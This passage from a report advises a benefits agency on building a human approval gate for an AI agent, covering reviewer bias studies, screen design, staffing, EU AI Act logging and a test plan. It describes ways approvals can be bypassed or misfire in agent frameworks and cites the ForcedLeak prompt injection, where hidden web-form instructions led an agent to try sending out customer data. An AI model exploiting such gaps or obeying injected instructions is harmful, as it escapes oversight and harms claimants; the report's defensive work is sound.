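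Reviewers may also become more lenient over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of the period to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so a general relaxation of standards doesn't explain the rise. However, the agents may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure code quality.

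### When people reject good advice

Reviewers can also reject proposals that are right. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found both problems in one experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some chose alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

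The professionals followed the generic and fair AI systems equally. The generic AI shifted their choices against women and Italians despite the warning. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference but not their nationality bias.

Yet they didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred an applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy and in the general public both discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The agency therefore has to watch for caseworkers who overturn sound proposals as well as those who approve everything.

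### Whether fewer cases and better information help

Supporters of human review can reply that many of these people had too many requests, too little expertise or nothing at stake. On this view, experts who see a few important cases and have good information will do better.

Some evidence supports this. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are larger decisions and come up less often, but users may reject one because they want a different approach, not because they found a mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on AI advice and found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks that matched their work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used paid online workers. *Oversight Has a Capacity*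 (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending every action for review was less safe than sending a selection, but this result follows from the fatigue built into the simulation.

The best support for well-informed review comes from a trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors could all consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained serious errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was, plus a score and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors.

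Other results are evidence against the reply. The 44 doctors in Pakistan had training, ample time and only six cases, but wrong advice still misled them. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

A better screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve participants used both this screen and an ordinary log of the agent's steps to judge finished tasks. They took 230 seconds to correctly spot a wrong answer with the new screen and 271 with the log. Their accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the log, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 12. When they accepted a wrong answer,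 their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the log.

Sending fewer cases to reviewers seems necessary but not sufficient. It gives a caseworker time to open the payslip, but the agent's proposal can still influence how they read it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. Of these, the agency controls the interface and accountability.

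### What the reviewer's screen should show

The screen should let a caseworker check a proposal against the evidence without relying on the agent's summary. Suppose the agent proposes refusing housing support because it takes a claimant's income to be 3,600 euros a month, above the limit of 1,500. The 3,600 euros on the income statement covers three months, so the claimant earns 1,200 a month and qualifies. A caseworker could easily accept the summary "income 3,600 euros, limit 1,500 euros", because the mistake is visible only on the statement.

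| What the screen shows | For this refusal |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Refuse housing support for claim 1042, with the letter the claimant would receive |
| The evidence | The income statement, open at the figure the agent used and with the dates visible |
| The rule | The limit of 1,500 euros a month and how to calculate income |
| What is missing | No payslip for the latest month |
| The consequence | No support from next month, and the claimant has an eviction notice |
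| The way to undo it | The agency can reopen the claim and pay arrears, but it can't undo an eviction |

Some common features can bias the caseworker. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks in their study added to participants' false confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement could have one even if the agent was wrong about it. The agency should show a check mark only when ordinary software has verified the fact, for example by recalculating a payment from the case data. It should also leave out the agent's confidence score and avoid preselecting an answer. The agent's explanation should be short and come after the evidence, since fluent writing may make a weak case seem stronger.

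Warnings about a particular case are more promising, given the result with the 72 doctors. The agency could have a second model look for problems and display a warning such as "The statement may cover more than one month". It should be more careful with green lights, because a caseworker may read less closely after seeing one. The trial tested the accuracy figure, score and traffic light together, so it's unclear whether the reassuring signals helped.

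Rejecting a proposal shouldn't take more work than approving it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections. At the agency, approving a refusal might take one click, while rejecting it could mean working out the award by hand. The caseworker should be able to choose "Keep the claim open" and pass the calculation to a colleague. If the agency adopts IMDA's suggestion of a written reason for high-risk actions, it should ask for one whichever way the caseworker decides.

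Reviewers also need to know what to look for. The participants Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people corrected 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. The agency's guidance should therefore focus on rules that are easy to misapply, such as which income counts and over what period.

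### Judging the case before seeing the proposal

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. One way to avoid it is to have the caseworker read the file and record a decision before the software shows the agent's proposal. If the two match, the decision goes ahead. If they differ, the caseworker reviews the case again and gives a reason for the final choice.

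This takes longer. If judging a refusal this way took 15 minutes instead of 8, the 100 daily refusals would need almost 12 more hours of work, and the agency would need nine reviewers instead of seven. A quicker version hides the proposal only until the caseworker has entered the fact that decides the case. In the example, the caseworker would read the statement and type in the claimant's monthly income. A caseworker who entered 1,200 euros would then see that the agent had used a different figure.

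The agency could use the short version for every refusal and the full version where the decision depends on judgment, such as whether two people live as a couple. Refusals and payments would have to share a queue, because a caseworker who opens a list called "Proposed refusals" already knows the agent's proposal. Seeing the proposal first does less harm for payments that depend on a simple calculation, since software can check the sum.

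### Who may review and who may not

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others. The groups were small (six beginners and seven advanced programmers), but the radiologists' results suggest the same. The agency should choose experienced benefits caseworkers, which also fits its legal duty to use competent reviewers, and then teach them which mistakes this agent makes.

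In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also "corrected" more figures that were right. The agency would therefore do well to have a mixture of views in the team rather than hire people for their scepticism. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, so paying for performance is unlikely to make up for a poor screen or too little time.

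Reviewers need to feel free to disagree. In interviews for the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Caseworkers will probably learn to approve if managers praise them for clearing the queue. The head of the review team should answer for missed errors as well as for delays.

Separation of duties excludes some people however competent they are. For any given proposal, the approval application should reject a decision from:

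- the claimant, or a caseworker who has a personal connection to them
- the caseworker who ran the agent on the claim or edited its proposal
- anyone who recently changed facts the decision depends on, such as the bank details
- anyone who can change the approval rules or the gate's software
- an AI agent, including one that uses a person's account

An employee who can both enter a new bank account and approve a payment to it could steal money without help. The case system already records who changed what, so the application can compare those names with the reviewer's login. The application can't detect most personal connections, so caseworkers have to declare them. Assigning cases at random also makes it harder for someone to pick a friend's claim.

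For the largest payments, the agency might require two reviewers. If each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. But a second caseworker who sees that a colleague has approved the payment will probably check it less carefully, so the software should hide the first decision until both have answered. Requiring two reviews for all 220 cases would take 13 reviewers.

### How many reviewers the agency needs

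Suppose a case takes 8 minutes on average. The 220 cases then take 1,760 minutes, or 29.3 hours, a day. A reviewer works six hours a day after breaks, meetings and training, and spends 80% of that time on cases. The rest allows for questions to colleagues and for quiet periods, since cases don't arrive evenly. Each reviewer therefore provides 4.8 hours of review:

> 29.3 hours ÷ 4.8 hours = 6.1, so the agency needs 7 reviewers

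The same sum shows what other approval rules would require.

| What waits for approval | Cases per day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 100 | 13.3 | 3 |
| Refusals and larger payments | 220 | 29.3 | 7 |
| All refusals and payments | 600 | 80.0 | 17 |
| All proposals | 2,000 | 266.7 | 56 |

If the agency sent all 2,000 proposals to seven reviewers, they would have about one minute for each.

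The agency needs seven reviewers at work every day, plus cover for holidays and illness. Six can handle only 216 cases, leaving four over on any day when one reviewer is absent. The number of reviewers depends heavily on the estimate of 8 minutes a case, which the agency should replace with its own figure after a trial. At 12 minutes a case, it would need ten reviewers.

If 3% of the 220 proposals are wrong, caseworkers see 6.6 errors a day. They would stop about four of these by catching 60%. That 60% is an assumption, and none of the experiments was done with benefits caseworkers. The table applies some of the rates measured in the experiments to the 6.6 errors.

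| Share of errors caught | Where the rate comes from | Errors stopped per day | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers and dangerous commands | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| 31% | Beck and colleagues, errors about the rules | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden code errors | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 60% | The agency's assumption | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 82% | Beck and colleagues, misspelled figures | 5.4 | 1.2 |

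Caseworkers can also overturn correct decisions. About 213 of the 220 proposals are correct, so if caseworkers wrongly overturned just 2% of those, they would make about four new mistakes a day, as many as they stopped. The new mistakes might still do less harm, because a family may lose its home when a refusal is wrongly approved, whereas the agency loses money or time when one is wrongly overturned. But wrongly blocking a payment hurts the claimant, so the agency should count both kinds of mistake.

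### Measuring the quality of review

The agency can estimate its catch rate with seeded errors, which are invented proposals with a known mistake. Hsu and colleagues recommend blocking them before they have any effect. AESIA would keep them out of live work. The agency could start with practice files, then add seeded cases to the live queue once it has shown that the executor never runs them. Each seeded case should concern an invented claimant, so that a software failure can't stop a real person's benefit.

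Five seeded cases a day add up to 100 in a month of 20 working days. If reviewers catch 60 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to judge the team, but each of the seven reviewers would have seen only about 14 cases, too few to compare individuals fairly. Over a year, each would see about 170.

Seeded errors test only for the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. If most are wrong digits, the team will look better than it is. Reviewers may also learn to recognise invented claimants, or become more alert because they expect a test. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a reminder to be careful may not last long.

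A second review of real cases can find mistakes nobody anticipated. Each day the software could pick 11 decisions at random, 5% of the total, and send them to another caseworker who sees neither the agent's proposal nor the first decision. At 15 minutes each, these reviews would take 2.75 hours, which, together with the seeded cases, would just fit into the seven reviewers' combined 4.3 spare hours a day.

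The sample will contain few errors, however. If reviewers miss 2.6 of the 6.6 errors, about 1.2% of approved proposals are wrong, and a month's sample of 220 would include about three. The agency could take more of the sample from refusals, where mistakes do the most harm. Two caseworkers can also make the same mistake, especially if the file lacks a document. Some disagreements reflect an unclear rule, and a senior caseworker should settle these. Successful appeals are a further check, but they don't include wrong refusals that claimants accept.

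The rejection rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers turn down, is easy to collect but can be misleading. A team that caught 60% of the agency's errors and made no mistakes of its own would reject only 1.8% of proposals and approve 98.2%, slightly above the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. Good reviewers can therefore have a high approval rate, and a high rejection rate may mean that the agent has got worse or that caseworkers distrust it.

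Yu and colleagues suggest checking long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. At the agency, even a good reviewer would have a 40% chance of approving any given 50 cases in a row, so a flag at 50 would mostly produce false alarms. Only about one in 40 runs of 200 cases would contain no rejection, so 200 is a more sensible point to check someone's work. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, and the agency could move people between claim types every few weeks.

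Time per case can help identify the worst reviews, since nobody can read an income statement and a tenancy agreement in five seconds. It is a weaker guide to the quality of slower reviews. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But Beck and colleagues found that people spent 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not.

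It also depends on what the clock measures. For the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed, the median time between request and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while they wrote fewer comments. The delay probably grew because requests waited longer in a queue. The agency should start timing when a caseworker opens the file, and record which documents they open. It shouldn't count clicks or typing, since the programmers who fixed hidden errors spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. It also shouldn't set a minimum time as a target, because people would leave the file open while doing something else.

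Caseworkers should see their own results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results halfway through, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase. The agency could explain a missed seeded error as soon as the caseworker approves it, while they still remember the file. It should use the results for training before discipline, or caseworkers will start rejecting sound proposals to protect themselves.

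The senior official in charge should set a minimum catch rate in advance. If the team stays below it after better training and more time per case, the agent should stop proposing refusals. It could still collect the documents and calculate the income, but caseworkers would make the decision themselves.

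## Keeping records and testing the gate

When a claimant appeals against a refusal, the agency has to show who made the decision, when, and on what evidence. The AI Act will require the agency to keep its system's logs for at least six months, but those logs may not include these details, so the agency needs its own record of each decision. It also has to test the gate before launch and after every upgrade, because some faults make an approval look successful when the approved action has not been carried out.

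### How long to keep the logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Future of Life Institute's copy of the article). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission's page). An agency that builds its own agent is probably both provider and deployer. If a cloud service holds the logs, the agency should check that the service doesn't delete them before the required period ends.

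The European Union left the text of all three articles unchanged in July 2026, when it postponed the rules for benefits systems to December 2027.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the match. The Act has no such list for systems used in benefits decisions, so a log could comply without identifying the caseworker.

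Data protection law, by contrast, limits how long the agency can keep personal data. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed period, but it requires organisations to delete the data once they no longer need it for their purpose. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act both apply unless data protection law provides otherwise. The agency therefore can't use the AI Act as a reason to keep everything indefinitely, but six months will often be too short. A claimant who appeals after two months may still be in court a year later, and both sides will need the record.

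The agency can set a different period for each kind of data:

- It keeps the decision record until the time for appeals has passed and any appeal has ended, and for at least six months.
- It deletes detailed traces of the agent's steps after six months, unless an appeal or investigation needs them.
- It leaves payslips and other documents in the case file, which has its own retention rules, and stores only references to them in the log.

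### A record of one refusal

In this invented example, the agent proposes refusing housing support because the claimant's income is above the limit, and the caseworker agrees.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Number 8812, from version 4.2 of the agent |
| Arguments | `refuse_claim(claim=2318, benefit="housing", reason="income above limit")` |
| Hash of the call | `9c41…e07a` (shortened) |
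| Rule that fired | "Refusals always wait", from version 17 of the approval rules |
| Evidence shown | Payslips for November and December, the income rule in force that day, and the draft letter |
| Reviewer | Caseworker 0417, logged in and authorised for housing claims |
| Times | Proposed 09:14:05, caseworker notified 09:14:07, file opened 10:32:40, decided 10:41:15 |
| Income the caseworker entered | 1,900 euros a month |
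| Decision | Refuse the claim |
| Reason | "Both payslips show 1,900 euros a month. The limit is 1,500 and no deductions apply." |
| Result | The executor matched the hash, and the benefits system confirmed the refusal at 10:41:19 |

The record should identify the exact version of each document the caseworker saw. If the claimant later uploads a corrected payslip, an auditor must be able to tell that the caseworker saw only the old one. The record should also identify the version of the approval rules, since another version might treat the claim differently.

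AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, the times of the notification and response, and any escalation. The agency should also log when the caseworker opened the file. Otherwise, this decision would appear to have taken an hour and a half, although the caseworker spent less than nine minutes on it.

Proposals that a caseworker rejects, or that nobody answers, need records too. Otherwise the agency couldn't measure how often its reviewers disagree with the agent or how often a claim waits too long. The 1,780 daily proposals that run without approval each need a shorter record that includes the rule that let them through.

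### What platform logs leave out

A workflow engine can log that a process paused at 09:14 and resumed at 10:41, but it often can't record who made the decision, because the approval application submits it from its own account. AWS therefore tells Step Functions customers to add the application's logs, which can include the reviewer's identity and reason.

Microsoft's tools leave a similar gap. *agent-framework-ag-ui 1.8.1* (2026) documents an adapter, software that translates between Agent Framework and AG-UI screens. Its sample answer identifies the conversation and the request and contains `"approved": true`, but has no field for the approver or the reason. The server may have the logged-in user's identity, but the application has to record it.

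The agent's conversation history is also poor evidence. In the adapter's default mode, the client program sends the history with each request, so a faulty or malicious client could alter it. Microsoft warns that a tool result in that history doesn't prove the tool ran. The agency should take the result from the benefits system and put the proposal number in every log so an auditor can match the entries.

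### Making later changes visible

Append-only storage accepts new entries but not changes or deletions, so someone who wrongly refused a claim can't rewrite the recorded reason after the claimant appeals. If caseworker 0417 made a typing error, the correction becomes a second entry with its own time and author.

An administrator may still be able to get around the storage settings and change entries. To make such changes visible, the software can include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone rewrites the reason in entry 500, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 501. The administrator could recalculate every later hash, so the agency should send the latest hash each day to someone outside the administrator's control, such as the national audit office. A recalculated chain wouldn't match that copy. None of this proves that an entry was true when the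 software wrote it.

The agency must be able to delete personal data even though the log is append-only. It can do this by keeping the claimant's details and the caseworker's reason in a separate store and putting only a hash of them in the chain. When the retention period ends, it deletes both from the store, and the chain can still be verified. Many records are short and predictable, so someone could work out their contents by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results with the stored hash. Adding a random number to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the agency deletes that number along with the record's contents. A regulator might still treat the hash as personal data, so the agency should ask its data protection officer before relying on this design.

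### The test plan

The agency should run these tests with invented claimants, on a copy of the whole system that includes the same agent service as the live system.

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves one refusal and one payment | The benefits and payment systems each show exactly one change |
| Rejection | Rejects one of each | Neither system changes |
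| Every route | Tries each gated action with every tool and account the agent can use | Nothing takes effect without an approval |
| Restart | Restarts each component while ten proposals wait | All ten are still there, and each runs once after approval |
| Double click | Sends the same payment approval twice at once | The claimant gets one payment |
| Changed arguments | Changes the amount after approval | Nothing runs, and a caseworker gets a new request |
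| Expiry | Approves one proposal after its deadline and leaves another approved until it lapses | Neither runs, and a person takes over each claim |
| Outage | Shuts down the approval application, the rule engine and the record store in turn | No gated action runs, and someone gets an alert |

The tester should judge each result from the benefits or payment system. The approval screen shows only what the software believes has happened.

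The test of every route starts with the list of the agent's tools and credentials. The agency can set an automatic check to fail whenever the agent has a tool that the approval rules don't mention. It should also compare all refusals in the benefits system with the approval records, because a refusal without an approval must have bypassed the gate. It can repeat this comparison daily in live service.

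A software framework can itself create a way around the approval gate. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a correction from 30 October for workflows written in Microsoft's declarative format. The framework now applies a function's approval requirement even if the workflow omits approval or turns it off. Before the correction, a team that checked only the function's own setting would have missed this gap.

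In the restart test, the ten proposals should come back with the same arguments and deadlines. Microsoft's adapter would probably fail with its default settings, because it keeps pending approvals inside the running process. Large applications often run as several copies, and a caseworker's answer may reach a different copy from the one that handled the request. The tester should therefore run at least two copies and send the answer to one that did not handle the request.

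To test the double click, the tester should send both approvals straight to the server, because the screen may disable the button after the first press. A second version of the test drops the payment system's reply, so that the executor has to retry with the same idempotency key.

Approval software can fail to catch arguments that change between the request and the answer. *Match AG-UI approval responses to requested arguments* (moonbox3, 2026) describes a change that Microsoft merged into the adapter in June. Before that, the adapter's list of pending approvals stored the function's name but not its arguments. It now stores both and ignores an answer that doesn't match, leaving the request open for another try. The agency could copy the automatic tests included with the change, which alter the arguments between request and answer.

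By November, however, the adapter also had a field called `editedArgs` for sending replacement arguments with an approval. An agency that treats every edit as a new proposal should send an approval with that field filled in and check that the executor doesn't act on it.

The expiry test has to check that the action is stopped and that the claim then reaches a person. According to Releasebot, the .NET version of Agent Framework has automatically rejected unanswered approval requests since October. That stops the action but doesn't by itself ensure that a person receives the claim.

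In the outage test, a slow service matters as much as a failed one. The tester should delay the rule engine's answer beyond the gateway's time limit and check that the gateway doesn't treat the missing answer as approval. If the record store is down, the executor should stop too, since it could otherwise refuse a claim without recording why. The agency then needs a manual way to make urgent payments.

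### An approval that never reached the agent

*Human-in-the-loop approvals*, a developer guide (Sattiraju, 2026), describes a fault that most of these tests would miss. It affects teams that use Microsoft's AG-UI adapter with a hosted agent, which runs on Microsoft's servers. Hosted agents became generally available on 9 July (Microsoft, 2026).

The adapter shows the hosted agent's approval request to the caseworker and should then send the caseworker's answer back to the agent. According to Sattiraju, the standard adapter instead resolves the approval locally, so the hosted agent never gets the answer and the tool never runs, even though the caseworker sees a normal reply.

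Sattiraju identifies the fault as issue 6652 in Microsoft's tracker and says it was open in mid-2026. It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed it since.

An earlier report in the same tracker, TsukasaIshimura's *Tool not executed after approval in Human-in-the-loop*, shows the symptom in an agent that ran inside the developer's own program. The developer tested packages from December 2025 with a tool that returned the date and wrote a line to the log whenever it ran. After the developer approved the call, the screen showed "Changes confirmed and applied successfully!" but the line never appeared. The adapter's own log recorded `Accepted: True`, so an auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the tool had run.

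The approval test would reveal this fault if the tester checks the payment system for the payment. The restart and double-click tests would too, because they also require an action to run. The tests for rejection, changed arguments, expiry and outages wouldn't reveal it. They check that an action doesn't run, so a gate that never runs anything passes them all. A test with a simulated agent could also miss the fault, because the break is between the adapter and Microsoft's servers.

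In live service, the agency can catch the same problem by raising an alert when an approved proposal has no result after, say, ten minutes. Payments that wait for the evening batch would need a longer limit.

Sattiraju also describes the opposite fault, in which a hosted agent runs an approved tool a second time. The first approval works correctly, but when someone later sends an unrelated message in the same conversation, the tool runs again without a new request. Sattiraju reproduced this by calling the hosted agent directly, which ruled out the adapter as the cause. The agent repeated the action when a message carried an identifier linking it to the response before it and that response had settled an approval.

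Sattiraju's workaround is to leave out the identifier after an approval, though the agent then loses some of its memory of the conversation. To test for the fault, the tester approves a payment, sends several unrelated messages and checks that the payment system still shows only one payment. The agency's own design gives more protection because its agent can only propose payments, and the executor makes each approved payment once.

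### When to repeat the tests

The agency should repeat the whole plan whenever it changes the agent's tools, the approval rules or the underlying software. Frameworks change quickly. Microsoft published seven Python versions of Agent Framework between 2 October and 13 November 2026, and the release notes for every one include a change to approvals. Most of these changes made approvals safer, but a correction can still break an application that relied on the old behaviour.

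The agency should therefore stay on its current version and upgrade only after the new one has passed testing. Sattiraju advises keeping a workaround until Microsoft has closed the issue and the test passes without the workaround.

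## What remains to be built and what it costs

On illustrative figures, the benefits agency would spend 120,000 euros building its approval gate and 420,000 euros a year on the people who review cases. Reviewers would still be the main cost even if the software took twice as much work as expected. No cloud provider supplies a complete gate, so the agency has to configure the provider's features, buy an independent product or write its own software, and will probably do some of each.

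### The three providers compared

This table combines the earlier ratings, with "configure" short for "available through configuration" and "customer" for "left to the customer".

| Requirement | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every covered action stops before it takes effect | Configure | Configure | Configure |
| 2. The pause is durable | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| 3. The request reaches a competent, authorised reviewer | Customer | Configure | Customer |
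| 4. The reviewer sees enough to judge | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| 5. The reviewer can refuse, change or stop | Customer | Configure | Customer |
| 6. Approval covers only the exact action shown | Configure | Configure | Configure |
| 7. Silence leads to a safe outcome | Configure | Configure | Configure |
| 8. The decision is recorded | Configure, except the reviewer's identity and reason | Configure | Configure, except the reviewer's identity and reason |
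| 9. The quality of review is checked | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Microsoft leads because Power Automate supports named approvers and custom answers. But with 220 approvals a day, the agency would probably want its own approval queue and screen on any of the three clouds.

AWS has a seven-step checklist for human approval, which runs from classifying risks to looking for signs of reviewer fatigue, and the customer has to carry out every step. For the agency, the remaining work falls into six parts:

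- **Interception:** write the approval rules, put the executor in front of the benefits and payment systems, and remove any other access the agent has to them.
- **State and resumption:** store proposals, enforce deadlines, recheck the facts and prevent double payments.
- **Approval application and identity:** show caseworkers the evidence, check their logins and authority, and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest.
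- **Records:** link each proposal to the reviewer, the reason and the result in the benefits system.
- **Tests:** run the whole test plan on a copy of the system.
- **Legal and process work:** establish what national law lets the agency automate, agree the payment threshold, write guidance for reviewers and plan the quality checks.

### How other agent products request approval

Existing agent products are a poor model for most of this work because they generally request approval from the person already using the agent. Wang and colleagues examined 21 widely used systems, most of them for coding or office work, as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen could request approval during a task, but they differed in how much one approval covered.

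| What one approval covers | Examples | What it would mean for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One command or tool call | Cursor, a code editor with an agent; Manus, a general-purpose agent | A caseworker decides each refusal |
| A plan | Devin, a coding agent | A caseworker approves a plan for a batch of claims before seeing the individual refusals |
| A whole session | GitHub's Copilot CLI, if the user chooses this | One approval releases every refusal until the session ends |
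| A step outside a sandbox, a closed environment for the agent's work | OpenAI's Codex | Every refusal needs approval, because it changes an outside system |

Sandboxes can reduce the number of approval prompts. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in Claude Code. But the agency can't save reviewers' time this way, because a refusal takes effect only once it leaves the sandbox.

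The answers people can give also vary. ChatGPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, let users only allow or deny an action. The most common design adds an option to remember the answer, for the session or permanently. LangChain also lets the reviewer edit the action. Devin and Microsoft's Agent Framework accept comments. Cursor lets administrators choose between allowing an action, warning about it, requiring an extra check and denying it.

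Most approval prompts show little or nothing more than the command. That may be enough for a programmer who can read it, but a caseworker can't tell from `refuse_claim(claim=1042)` whether the claimant qualifies.

The survey relied on public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the systems while a second made spot checks. It counts products that have an approval feature, so it doesn't show how well people review the requests. Some of its findings are already out of date. In April, none of the 21 systems automatically compared an agent's actions with the user's request, but Google's semantic governance preview now does. On most plans, Claude Code has since replaced its prompts with a classifier. A supplier can change within months how its product requests approval, so the agency's GDPR compliance shouldn't depend on one product's prompt.

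### Configure, buy or build

The consultancy Bain argues that the major cloud platforms now bundle many of the controls agents need, so most organisations only have to choose a platform and decide where to add their own controls. The comparison table partly supports this. All three providers can store a waiting request for days, and the agency would gain little by writing its own software for that. But Bain's list of bundled features consists of identity, a register of agents, a gateway, evaluation and monitoring. It doesn't include a screen for caseworkers or a way to find out whether they notice mistakes.

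Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), writing for PwC, another consultancy, make the opposing case in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*. They argue that a platform's controls stop at its boundary, while a transaction may cross several platforms. Their example is an unnamed technology company with agents on four platforms. When a Salesforce agent closed a deal, an Oracle agent recorded the revenue, an SAP agent bought outside services to fulfil it and a Workday agent updated the sales commission. Each agent had permission for its own step. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the company's margin on the deal.

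Requiring approval on each platform might not have helped, because the reviewer needed to see the whole deal, and someone approving a commission in Workday wouldn't necessarily have seen the costs in SAP. Bain's argument therefore suits an agency with one agent on one cloud, while PwC's becomes stronger as agents spread across several clouds.

Bain and PwC sell advice on AI, and AWS earns money when customers adopt its platform. Millward reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told its partner firms in December that customers "need your help" to put the new tools into service. That was a sales message, but it also suggests that AWS doesn't expect every customer to manage alone.

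AvePoint's *When Does an AI Agent Need a Human in the Loop?* (2026) promotes the company's governance software. It argues for human approval by citing ForcedLeak, a flaw researchers found in Salesforce's agents in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in a web form that made an agent try to send customer data to the attacker's address. Salesforce's remedy included a list of trusted addresses, a fixed rule that doesn't need a reviewer. The agency should look for rules like this before it hires people to catch the same problem.

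Independent gateways can add approvals without tying the agency to one cloud. PolicyLayer advertises a hosted gateway that allows a call, denies it or requires approval, a choice that AgentCore Policy doesn't appear to offer. TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Approvals* describes a gateway that holds a call, notifies the approvers by email, Slack, PagerDuty or Teams, and lets them record a reason. Administrators choose who may approve calls to each MCP server. These features meet much of the third requirement, which AWS leaves to the customer.

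However, TrueFoundry's approvals are too broad for refusing claims. Each approval lets a particular person or agent call a particular tool with any arguments for a set time. Suppose the agent calls `refuse_claim` for claim 1042 at 09:00 and claim 1043 at 09:05. Both calls share one pending request. If a caseworker approves it at 09:20 and the approval lasts 30 minutes, the agent can refuse any claim until 09:50. At 100 refusals in an eight-hour day, it would refuse about six claims in that time without separate review. A shorter period would reduce the number but wouldn't tie the approval to one claim.

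The agent must also repeat the call after approval, and the model could change the reason for the refusal when it does. If the caseworker rejects the request, the agent's next call creates a new one. The product would better suit a maintenance task, where someone gives an agent half an hour to work on a system. Before buying any gateway, the agency should ask whether an approval covers the exact arguments and whether the product runs the stored call or waits for the agent to repeat it.

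An agency that builds its own gate can start with open-source parts. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a component that checks each tool call against configurable rules, pauses the agent when a person needs to decide and saves its state. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a similar handler from AWS and recommends the framework's lower-level pause feature for anything more complicated than approving or denying a call. The agency would need that feature because its caseworkers can also ask for a document. It would still have to keep the executor outside the framework, where the agent can't bypass it.

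If the agency runs one agent on one cloud, it should configure the provider's workflow engine and gateway, and build its own executor, caseworkers' screen and decision record. An independent gateway becomes worth its price when agents run on several platforms, provided that it ties each approval to one exact action.

### Agents on several clouds

Suppose the agency's housing agent runs on AWS and a disability agent runs on Microsoft's cloud. In the same month, the housing agent pays a claimant 700 euros and the disability agent pays the same person 600 euros. Each system's total is below 1,000 euros, so both payments go through, although the claimant has received 1,300 euros and the second payment should have waited for human approval.

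The cloud platforms' own rules don't solve this. According to AWS, its temporal policies can keep a running total only of earlier actions in the same session. The agency needs a single 30-day total in its own database, which the executor checks before every payment from either agent.

Approval settings don't carry over between platforms either. AvePoint points out that an approval workflow in Microsoft's Copilot Studio doesn't apply to an agent in Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for company agents, so someone has to maintain two versions and keep them consistent. If a developer raised the payment threshold in one and forgot the other, similar claimants would get different treatment.

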